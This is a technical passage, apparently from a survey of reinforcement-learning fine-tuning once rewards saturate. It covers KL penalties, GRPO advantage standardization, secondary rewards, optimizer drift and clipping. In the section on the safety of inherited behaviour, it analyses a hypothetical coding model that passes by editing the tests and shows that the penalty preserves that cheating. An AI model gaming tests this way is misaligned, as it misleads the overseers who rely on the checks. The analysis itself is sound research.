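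$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\eta\,C\,[q(1-q)]^{3/2}-\beta\,q(1-q)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-q_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]$$

C is a number of at most 2 that depends on how concentrated the successes and the failures are. The first term removes failures and the second restores them. For any β above zero, the two terms cancel at exactly one failure rate, between zero and the reference's, and the policy moves toward that rate from either side. If the checker's scores carry no information about correctness, the policy settles at the reference's failure rate. If the checker is wrong more often than chance, the policy ends up failing more often than the reference, but the penalty keeps it from failing every time.

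The equation probably overestimates how many failures remain near the maximum reward. Ordinary softmax gradients would multiply the penalty term by another factor of q(1−q), so it would shrink along with the reward term, and the balance would then match Mroueh's. The coding experiments by Rad and colleagues don't show which balance is correct because they set β to zero.

Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters using a KL penalty with β = 0.1. After one pass through grade-school math problems, the model's success rate on held-out questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. The formula predicts nearly 100% on any question that the reference sometimes answers correctly, so the run ended far from its equilibrium.

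### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty discussed so far is the *reverse* KL divergence, an average over the policy's own outputs. The *forward* divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's outputs instead, so it becomes large when the policy stops producing something that the reference produces. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum under a forward penalty as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

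where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Successful outputs share the same denominator, so they keep their reference proportions here too. The difference is in the failures. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimal success rate under each penalty, and for a reference that succeeds 30% of the time its formulas give these failure rates:

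| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 6.8% |
| 0.04 | 0.000000003% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.07% |

When β is small, the failure rate under the forward penalty is roughly β times the reference's failure rate, so it falls in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", as textbooks often do, can mislead when the policy is flexible. They show that this intuition comes from models too simple to match the target.

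Experiments favor different KL directions for different goals. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained models on math, then on general chat, and measured how much of their math ability they kept. On a scale where 0 is the math score after chat training without a penalty and 100 is the score before chat training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26 with reverse KL and 73 with forward KL. For a 4-billion-parameter model, reverse KL did worse than no penalty. The chat reward was an open-ended score, so these models still had reward to gain during chat training.

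### A penalty in the loss or in the reward

GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where it acts separately from the advantages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Correct answers then no longer earn the same reward. One that has become more common than it was under the reference policy earns less than one that has become rarer. Suppose a group of eight contains six copies of the leading success from the three-response example and two of the other. At β = 0.001, their adjusted rewards differ by 0.0012. Because all eight have the same task reward, β cancels out if the trainer standardizes the adjusted rewards. The six then get −0.58 each and the two get +1.73 each, however weak the penalty is.

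Whether the KL penalty is placed in the reward or the loss also determines whether training follows the intended gradient. Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two estimators in each position. The simpler one, log(π/π_ref), gives the true reverse-KL gradient on average when it is in the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so training logs can show a KL penalty that exerts no average pull toward the reference policy. GRPO's estimator, ρ − 1 − log ρ with ρ = π_ref/π, has the correct average value but the wrong gradient.

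*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) found that GRPO's KL penalty essentially acts as the forward divergence, which the paper calls "reverse". If we treat an answer as a single choice, the penalty adds β(ρ − 1) to its weight in the update, where β is the penalty coefficient and ρ is the answer's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If a failure made up 50% of the reference's answers but only 1% of the policy's, ρ is 50. At β = 0.04, the default in the TRL training library in early 2025, the penalty adds 1.96 to the failure's weight. If it is the only failure in a group of eight, it also gets an advantage of −2.65. Once its probability falls to 0.5%, the penalty adds 3.96 and outweighs the advantage. Failures that the reverse-KL formula would practically eliminate can therefore persist under GRPO at a rate near 1%.

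Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MATH. The configuration with the correct gradient was stable and gave better results on math and college-level science questions. GRPO's configuration was also stable. The simple estimator in the loss caused instability in several runs, and GRPO's estimator in the reward caused training to collapse.

### How safe the inherited behavior is

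The best argument that a KL penalty keeps behavior safe after saturation is a bound that follows from the formula for the optimum. With a binary reward, no output can become more than 1/p_ref times as likely as it was under the reference. If the reference's success rate, p_ref, is 30%, the limit is about 3.3, so an outlandish scheme with a probability of one in a billion stays below four in a billion. *Quantilizers*, a proposed type of cautious agent, rely on a similar bound. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, likewise conclude that a method whose target reweights a frozen reference can only preserve or reweight behaviors the reference already has.

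The bound gives little protection when the reference already behaves badly or rarely succeeds. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly on 1% of attempts, passes by editing the tests on 2%, and fails on the rest. Conditioned on success, the model cheats 67% of the time. Both ways of passing earn the same reward, so the penalty preserves their two-to-one ratio. For the same reason, if the reference hoards coins in 90% of its successful episodes, the optimal coin agent hoards in 90% of its episodes.

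The divergence also measures how improbable text is under the reference, regardless of how harmful it is. When the policy starts on a plan that the reference follows once in 100 attempts, the log-ratio rises by log 100, or about 4.6, and it rises little more if the rest of the text is ordinary. A thousand tokens of gibberish, each with a 1% probability under the reference, add 1,000 times as much. The penalty is therefore much better at keeping text fluent than at preventing a fluent answer from carrying out a bad plan.

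All of this describes the optimum, and the penalty weights in common use can be too small to bring a policy to it. In the sail-problem runs, for example, a weight of 0.001 changed little. The penalty also applies only to the prompts on which the trainer computes it, so the policy may move away from the reference on other prompts without being penalized.

### Narrowing, resetting or dropping the penalty

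*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes a penalty, CoKL, that compares the trained policy with the reference only on their correct answers. It keeps the part of the KL divergence that depends on the mix of correct answers and drops the parts that pull the policy toward failure. For any β above zero, the best policy then always succeeds and gives the different correct answers in exactly the same proportions as the reference. The method needs a stored set of correct answers from the reference, so it has nothing to preserve on prompts where the reference produced none. In a test of how well models retained math ability after chat training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75 with CoKL and 73 with forward KL, and it also learned the chat task slightly better with CoKL.

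A fixed reference can also slow the approach to the maximum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a task in which the starting model gives the best response on at least one attempt in six. Plain policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare even as average reward rises, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect policy has a noticeable effect only after most of the drop in the best response's probability. This can't happen on a single prompt with a binary reward, because the average reward is then the probability of a best response.

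One solution is to reset the reference to the latest policy from time to time. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference that still produces good responses. With exact optimization, *n* stages at strength β lead to the same policy as one stage at β/n. With an initial success rate of 30% and β = 0.5, the failure rate falls to 24%, 4.1%, 0.6%, 0.08% and 0.01% over five stages.

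Resets would still preserve the original proportions among successes if each stage ran to its exact optimum. In practice, a stage ends before the penalty has undone the shift in proportions that occurred during it, and the next reference includes that shift. If the split among successes has moved from 60/40 to 70/30 by the time of a reset, the penalty then pulls the policy toward 70/30. A reset after saturation makes the policy and its reference identical, so there is no pull until the policy moves again. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with a reference that follows a moving average of the policy, so the pull toward older behavior fades gradually.

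Published training methods differ widely in how they use the KL penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek's models and ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, as examples of resetting the reference policy, and show that the algorithms behind the Kimi models have a similar effect. DAPO and SimpleTIR, a method for training models to use tools, omit the penalty to encourage exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common weight among runs that keep it. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can help stabilize training when rollouts come from an older version of the policy, so trainers have a reason to use one even when they aren't trying to preserve behavior.

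Without a KL penalty, a policy may still stay near its starting point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training starts from the base model and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy usually has little time to move far. How close it stays depends on when training stops, and no term in the objective pulls it back if it keeps changing after the reward saturates.

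## Secondary rewards once every answer is correct

Trainers often add smaller terms to the main reward, such as a bonus for brevity, a check on formatting or a judge model's score for style. These terms change the rewards, unlike a KL penalty in the loss or an entropy bonus, so they can produce nonzero advantages even in a group where every answer is correct.

### A cap on one part of the reward

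Suppose a math answer earns 1 for a correct result plus 0.01 times a judge's score for style. Policies that always answer correctly no longer tie, because those with higher style scores earn more. If the style score has no upper limit, neither does the total reward, so the policy again gains from going to extremes, this time in whatever style the judge scores highly.

Some secondary rewards run out too. A format check that gives 1 or 0 stops separating answers once they all pass, whereas finely graded judge scores rarely tie exactly. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, used a length reward that falls between these cases. For an answer of L tokens and a reference length ℓ, it is

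$$s=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\left(\frac{\max(L-\ell,\,0)}{\ell}\right)^2\right\}$$

With a reference length of 500 tokens, correct answers of 300 and 500 tokens both earn 1, one of 550 earns 0.99, and one of 1,000 earns 0. Policies that always answer correctly within 500 tokens therefore all receive the same reward again.

### Why the size of the difference cancels

Take eight correct answers, seven of them within the reference length and one at 550 tokens. Write δ for the long answer's shortfall, here 0.01. Its reward is 7δ/8 below the group's mean, the other rewards are δ/8 above it, and the standard deviation is δ/√8. The long answer's standardized advantage is therefore

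$$A=\frac{-7\delta/8}{\delta/\sqrt8}=-\frac{7}{\sqrt8}\approx-2.47$$

The shortfall δ cancels, so the long answer gets −2.47 and the others get +0.35 whether the long answer exceeds the limit by 5 tokens or by 500. (Leng and colleagues divide by seven when computing the variance. Dividing by eight, as in the earlier examples, gives −2.65.) A lone wrong answer among seven right ones gets the same −2.47 when correctness is the only reward.

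At δ = 0, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The advantage jumps as soon as δ is above zero because standardization divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's spread. Shrinking δ shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant until both are zero. In practice, implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage change steeply but continuously. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, a shortfall of about three millionths already gets half the full penalty, and a single token over the 500-token limit lowers the reward by slightly more than that.

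GRPO standardizes the total reward, so the weight on the secondary term also cancels in an all-correct group, as it does for a KL penalty inside the reward. Reducing the weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 has no effect in such a group. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardizes each part of the reward separately, then applies the weights and adds the parts. Halving the weight in GDPO halves the penalty, but δ still cancels.

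The same secondary reward has much less influence while failures remain. If GRPO's group contains one wrong answer, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.35, and a correct answer that scores 0.01 below the other correct ones gets an advantage only 0.03 lower. Once every answer is correct, that gap grows to 2.83, about 100 times as large. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the difference in score.

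Without standardization, the long answer gets −0.00875 and the others get +0.00125. These advantages shrink smoothly to zero as δ does. They still push the policy toward shorter answers, but more slowly than any remaining difference in correctness would push it toward correct ones. But if every group in the batch is a near-tie, the Adam optimizer eventually restores much of the update's size, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

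### A cost for each move

Now suppose the coin agent, which earns 1 for collecting at least ten coins, also loses 0.0001 for every move but nothing for standing still. In the earlier group of three stopper, three collector and two wanderer episodes, suppose they all reach the tenth coin after equally many moves, with 20 steps left. The collectors and wanderers keep moving, so they lose 0.002 more than the stoppers. With standardization, each stopper episode gets an advantage of +1.21 and each of the others gets −0.72. Without it, the advantages are +0.00125 and −0.00075.

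The penalty for moving now gives the agent a reason to stop. The cap only ensures that an eleventh coin adds no reward to offset that penalty. If the designer instead added a bonus of 0.0001 per extra coin, and only some episodes collected extra coins, standardization would favor collecting just as strongly. The sign of the tiny term determines which behavior training reinforces, almost regardless of the term's size. Anyone who sees a trained agent stop at ten coins should therefore check for such a term before attributing the behavior to the cap.

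The penalty for each move also applies before the tenth coin. An agent that collects ten coins in 15 fewer moves and then wanders for ten moves earns more reward than one that takes the slower route and stops at the tenth coin. Training therefore favors the fewest total moves, which could mean taking a shorter but riskier path to the first ten coins.

### When brevity outweighs correctness

Standardization can even make a policy give up reliability worth far more than the secondary reward. Suppose a model checks its work on half of its rollouts. Checking reduces its failure rate from 3% to 1%, which adds 0.02 to expected reward, but lowers the length reward by 0.001. In the 85% of groups of eight that contain no failure, standardization scales that small loss up to a full-sized penalty. Averaged over all groups, GRPO pushes against checking about 30 times as hard as the remaining failures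 push for it. Without standardization, the update follows expected reward, where the gain from checking is 20 times the loss.

Leng and colleagues found that a length reward greatly reduced accuracy, although their experiments don't isolate this mechanism. They trained three models on a mixture of math, coding, instruction following and writing for 300 steps of 512 prompts, with groups of eight. Every task had a length reward, and writing also had a reward-model score. A wrong math answer earned no length reward. Before training, they removed math problems that the starting model had solved on all eight attempts, so any saturated math problems became saturated during training.

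The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, in percent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, no secondary rewards | 49.2 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GDPO, secondary rewards at half weight | 43.3 | 47.4 | 52.8 |
| GDPO, secondary rewards at full weight | 41.3 | 46.6 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, full weight | 41.6 | 45.7 | 50.9 |
| GRPO, full weight, no division by the standard deviation | 40.9 | 47.6 | 53.4 |
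| CONCUR, full weight | 48.8 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

CONCUR gives every correct math answer in a group the average secondary score of the group's correct answers, but keeps the difference between correct and wrong answers. When all the answers in a group are correct, the length reward then has no effect and the answers are tied again. A control run without this step scored at least 6.6 points lower on every model, so most of the damage came from ranking correct answers by length.

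In the 4-billion-parameter GDPO run, however, only 16% of the math groups used for updates were all correct late in training. Much of the ranking therefore took place in groups that still contained failures. The length reward was also large, since a response twice the reference length lost a full point, as much as a correct answer earned. A strong preference for brevity can lower accuracy even without standardization. This may be why removing the division helped GRPO by only about two points on the larger models and not at all on the smallest.

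Dropping the secondary rewards lowered writing scores by 4.6 to 8.7 points, because those rewards covered qualities that the main writing score did not measure.

### Experiments on standardizing near-ties

Near-ties are a bigger problem when the reward comes from a learned model, because its scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus a random error. If eight answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and standardization enlarges it to the same size as a real difference in quality. Random errors favor no particular kind of answer on average, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for long answers, would push the policy the same way in every group.

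They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 user prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard. In both tests, a judge model compares answers. The division made little difference on math with right-or-wrong rewards, which fits their explanation because those rewards contain no noise.

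Nearly equal rewards can destabilize training even without a secondary term. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy math problems and separately on 5,000 drawn mostly from harder ones. On the easy problems, the rewards soon became almost identical, and dividing by their standard deviation across the whole batch made the updates too large. Removing the division made training more stable and improved test accuracy. On the hard problems, where rewards stayed spread out, removing it made little difference.

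In the same study, subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's own. This also limits the effect of near-ties. If failures on other prompts keep the batch's standard deviation at 0.3, the answer that falls short by 0.01 gets an advantage of about −0.03 instead of −2.47. If the whole batch saturates, dividing by its standard deviation no longer limits the effect.

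A fixed multiplier avoids this problem. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine a rubric score, a judge's overall grade and automatic checks of format and length. They subtract the group's mean from each reward and multiply the result by 6, to avoid unstable rescaling when the rewards are close. In their groups of 16, an answer that scores 0.01 below the rest gets an advantage of −0.06, compared with −3.75 under standardization. They also reduce the weight of the overall grade to zero over 800 steps, because answers to the same prompt become too similar for the grade to distinguish them well. Average benchmark scores rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points across four models, but those gains come from the whole method, not just the multiplier.

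A secondary reward does not always break ties between equally good answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for answers that differ from the others in their group. In a group of two, each answer differs from the other by the same amount, so two equally good answers earn the same bonus, and GRPO gives both an advantage of zero whether they are different or identical. In a group of eight, unusual answers earn a larger bonus than common ones, but the average update still gives the bonus only 3/7 of its proper weight.

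Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a reward that combined quality and variety. The number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.3 to 2.7 with groups of two answers and to 3.5 with groups of eight. When the trainer instead credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the number rose to about 4.6 with either group size.

### Training only on solved problems

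In the *Save Your Saturated Data* experiments on MATH problems that the models had solved eight times out of eight, Yang and colleagues also tested secondary rewards. They used about 4,300 problems, two passes through the data, groups of eight and a KL weight of 0.001. The table gives average scores over the eight benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
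|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Irrelevant text added to the problems | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Sampling temperature raised from 1 to 1.5 | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Reward-model score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Judge's score for reasoning added | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Judge's score for variety added | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Two imaginary zeros added to the rewards | 29.15 | 32.90 |
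| Three imaginary zeros added to the rewards | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Most of these figures come from single runs. For the smaller model, three runs of plain GRPO averaged 29.38 (standard deviation 0.41), and three runs with deliberately wrong solutions averaged 32.04 (standard deviation 0.60). Gaps of less than a point may therefore be chance, but the wrong solutions improved the average by 2.66 points.

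Among the secondary scores, the reward model's score helped both models, the score for reasoning helped only the smaller one, and the score for variety hurt both. All three had a weight of 0.5, but standardization cancels the weight when every answer in a group is correct. A smaller weight would therefore not have reduced the variety score's effect in those groups. The effect there depended on which correct answers scored higher.

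Plain GRPO's gain on the larger model probably came from failures that the first eight attempts had missed. More failures alone don't seem to be enough, because raising the temperature also produces them, yet it slightly lowered the larger model's score. The failures produced at a higher temperature may be less useful, for example because random word choices derail an otherwise sound solution.

### Larger updates and better contrasts

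The imaginary zeros test whether a larger update is enough. With *k* zeros added to a group of G correct answers, each correct answer gets

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

In a group of eight correct answers, each answer's advantage is +0.47 with two added zeros and +0.97 with eight. If the policy always succeeds, the effects of these equal advantages cancel on average, so each update only reinforces whichever answers the trainer sampled. If the policy can still fail, the zeros encourage success because only all-correct groups receive them.

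A larger update isn't reliably better. On the larger model, every version did worse than plain GRPO, which averaged 38.74. The versions with one, two, three and eight zeros averaged 36.60, 32.90, 35.87 and 32.36, respectively. On the smaller model, two zeros did about as well as plain GRPO and three did modestly better.

The deliberately wrong solutions add information about what to avoid. The model writes them as a student with one plausible misconception would, and the trainer treats them as answers to the ordinary problem. With six correct and two wrong solutions in a group, each correct one gets +0.54 and each wrong one −1.62. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of producing the wrong solutions, all with these same advantages:

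| How the wrong solutions were made | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the final answer of a correct solution | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Continuing a partial solution toward a wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
| Writing a whole solution from a misconception | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The numbers that GRPO used were identical, so the text of the wrong solutions must explain the differences. Replacing only the final answer worked worst, probably because every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so training penalized sound reasoning along with the wrong number. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME dropped to 4.0%, compared with 27.4% after plain GRPO.

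Wrong solutions written from a misconception also helped when only some of the training problems were saturated. In the mixtures that Yang and colleagues tried, these solutions raised the average by 1.8 to 3.1 points over plain GRPO. In another run, the trainer checked every ten steps for newly solved problems and began adding wrong solutions to those as well. By step 80, it had found 443 more, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%.

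The benefit was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average was 25.63, up from 24.97 with plain GRPO. Its score on Minerva, a set of science and math problems, rose from 14.0 to 20.6, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 72.4 to 67.2.

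## Drift when rewards no longer differ

A policy can keep changing on a prompt after all its rollouts earn the same reward, even without a secondary reward, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The optimizer may still be applying earlier updates, training on other prompts changes the same weights, and the checker may make mistakes. If this drift makes the policy fail, failures reappear in its groups and training corrects them. But if the drift only turns a stopper into a collector, the reward doesn't push the policy back, because both earn 1.

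### What the optimizer does without a gradient

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. One, *m*, averages recent gradients, and the other, *v*, averages their squares. At each step with gradient *g*,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \text{movement} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

where η is the learning rate. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The calculations below leave out a correction that matters only early in a run and a tiny constant in the denominator.

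Suppose the gradient has had the same value for thousands of steps. Then m = g and √v = |g|, so each step moves the weight by η. If the gradient now drops to zero, *m* shrinks by 10% per step and √v by only 0.05%. The remaining movement adds up to

$$\eta\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^{n} = \eta\,\frac{0.9005}{1-0.9005} \approx 9\,\eta$$

Momentum therefore adds about nine steps' worth of movement, nearly all of it within 30 steps. This is small compared with a run of several hundred updates, and it would be smaller if the earlier gradients had varied in sign.

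Now suppose a long quiet spell has brought both averages close to zero, and a single gradient *g* arrives. It sets *m* to 0.1g and √v to √0.001 |g|, or about 0.032|g|. The first step is 3.2η, and momentum from the same gradient adds more:

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-0.9005} \approx 32\,\eta$$

In a steady stream, each gradient contributes a total of η, so the isolated one moves the weight about thirty times as far. But the quiet spell has to be very long, because *v* shrinks by only 0.1% per step. If the isolated gradient is as large as the earlier ones, its total effect depends on the length of the spell as follows:

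| Steps without a gradient | Movement caused by the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0η |
| 1,000 | 1.7η |
| 3,000 | 4.5η |
| 7,000 | 23η |
| 10,000 | 31η |

Few runs go 7,000 updates without any gradient, and occasional gradients are more likely near the maximum reward. If a gradient of size g arrives every 100 steps, Adam's *v* settles near g²/100, and each gradient moves the weight about ten times as far as it would in a steady stream. The policy therefore changes only about ten times more slowly when gradients are a hundred times rarer. Adam enlarges the effect of a rare gradient whether it comes from a real failure or a checker error.

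Weight decay is much weaker. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, whether or not there is a gradient, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is typical for this kind of training. With λ = 0.01, a common default, each step would shrink a weight by five parts in a billion, so shrinking it by 1% would take two million steps. One ordinary Adam step changes a weight of 0.02 as much as 5,000 steps of decay. In 32-bit arithmetic the decay has no effect, because 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. This is consistent with the sail-problem runs, where weight decay made no visible difference.

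### Training on other prompts

Shared weights are a much larger source of drift. Suppose the trainer updates the policy on answer *y* to prompt *x*, with advantage A. After one small step of plain gradient ascent, the log-probability of some answer *y′* to another prompt *x′* changes by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

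The reward on *x′* doesn't appear in this formula. If the two gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing *y* also reinforces *y′*, even if the policy already solves *x′* every time.

Suppose the coin agent also trains on a second, unsolved level that requires thirty coins. Reinforcing long collecting runs there may also make it collect more than the ten coins it needs on the first level. Its reward on the first level stays at 1, so training there doesn't reverse the change. If the new habits made it miss the tenth coin, it would start failing again and training would correct the problem, provided the trainer still samples that level and hasn't permanently removed it as solved.

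The effect on solved problems can be large. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on one problem at a time, with 16 rollouts per update. At one point, the model solved a family of related problems on 64 of 64 attempts. Retraining it on an earlier problem raised its success on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but its success on the mastered family fell to 23 out of 64. This is a single case, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

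Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced such forgetting in a small image classifier in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained it on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right label. When the GRPO data consisted mainly of the rare digits, the share of test images that the model classified correctly at least once in several attempts rose at first and then fell. The loss on the common digits increased throughout.

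*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that as a language model learned to solve some problems, it became less confident in correct solutions to others. This interference grew during training and correlated strongly with a decline in the share of test problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports similar losses. Some problems that the starting model couldn't solve became solvable by the second pass through the data, but were unsolvable again by the twentieth.

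Training on other prompts can change the style of answers as well as their accuracy. According to *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), entropy usually falls during math training and rises during chat training, and each change affects later training in the other domain. Adding chat prompts to a run could therefore make the answers to solved math problems more varied, even though no math reward favors variety.

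### Clipping under random rewards

A policy can also drift in a consistent direction when the rewards contain no information, because the clipping in PPO and GRPO biases the updates. If a coin flip decides each reward, training is as likely to reinforce an answer as to penalize it, so without clipping the updates should cancel on average.

Clipping has two parts, which take effect once a batch has changed the policy. *Clip-high* stops further reinforcement of a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. *Clip-low* stops further penalties on a token once its probability has fallen by more than a set fraction. A probability that starts at 99% can't rise by 20%, and it seldom falls that far within one batch, so clipping mostly affects rare tokens. Clip-high makes the policy more predictable by limiting these tokens' gains but not their losses, and clip-low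 makes it more random by doing the reverse.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a proof of this covers simplified policies in which one token dominates each position. For natural policy gradient with random rewards, the entropy at a position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx c\,\Big[P_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{low}}[-\log\pi]-H\big)-P_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{high}}[-\log\pi]-H\big)\Big]$$

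P_low and P_high are the probabilities that the policy samples a token beyond the lower and upper limits, respectively, and the averages are over those tokens. The factor *c* is proportional to the learning rate and the average size of the advantages. Rare tokens have a large −log π, so both inner brackets are positive.

The assumption about dominant tokens fits language models fairly well. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. A randomly initialized model, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, showed no such trend in entropy when trained on random rewards.

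With both clipping limits at 20%, clip-high had a stronger effect than clip-low, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Park and colleagues also checked the result with AdamW, which their proofs don't cover. They copied a model after one update and gave each copy the same second update with different clipping rules. Clip-low alone raised entropy by about 0.0005, and clip-high alone lowered it by about 0.0016.

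Clip-high also matters when rewards are genuine. Across four math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of problems within 32 attempts when trained with clip-high and 58.5% when trained without it. Its average accuracy on single attempts barely changed, from 38.0% with clip-high to 38.2% without.

We can learn little from these experiments about a fully saturated policy, because when every advantage is zero, both terms of the clipped objective are zero and clipping does nothing, however far the policy has moved. Coin-flip rewards differ within 99.2% of groups of eight, while genuine rewards differ within only 0.8% of such groups for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Clipping can act only through those few groups, less than a hundredth as often as in the random-reward experiments.

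### The dispute over gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500, while several other model families gained little. They suggested that clipping makes answers the model was already likely to give even more likely. Others found signs that the MATH500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, so training might only have helped it recall memorized answers. These critics found lasting gains from correct rewards, but not from random ones, on newly generated arithmetic problems. A third group argued that the gains from random rewards came from details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

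Chen and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor contamination is the main cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as its gradients exploded. A smaller Qwen math model, which may have seen the same test problems, gained much less.

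They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small consistent bias can accumulate.

Their own explanation is that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. They define the "damage" from random rewards as how much weaker the push toward correct answers is than it would be with true rewards, and show that this damage is small when nearly all answers are correct. But the push from true rewards is just as small in that case. Coin-flip rewards give an average push of zero toward correct answers at every level of accuracy, so the argument may explain why accurate models are more stable, but not why they improve.

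*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the starting model affects the outcome. The study applied 500 updates with coin-flip rewards to 37 checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting models on newly generated arithmetic problems. None of the 200 runs that began from the main stage of pretraining finished with an accuracy of 50% or more, compared with 15 of the 96 runs from the next stage, which used more math and other selected data.

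Across the twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The largest average gain came from a checkpoint that started at 13.5%, where four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Thirty-five of the 96 runs reached 50% at some evaluation, but more than half of those had fallen back below it by the end.

The starting model mattered even when the training data were identical. Mao and colleagues trained two neighboring checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one reached 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one reached 9.5%. The prompt also mattered. When they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% still reached up to 68.5%. Without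 the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

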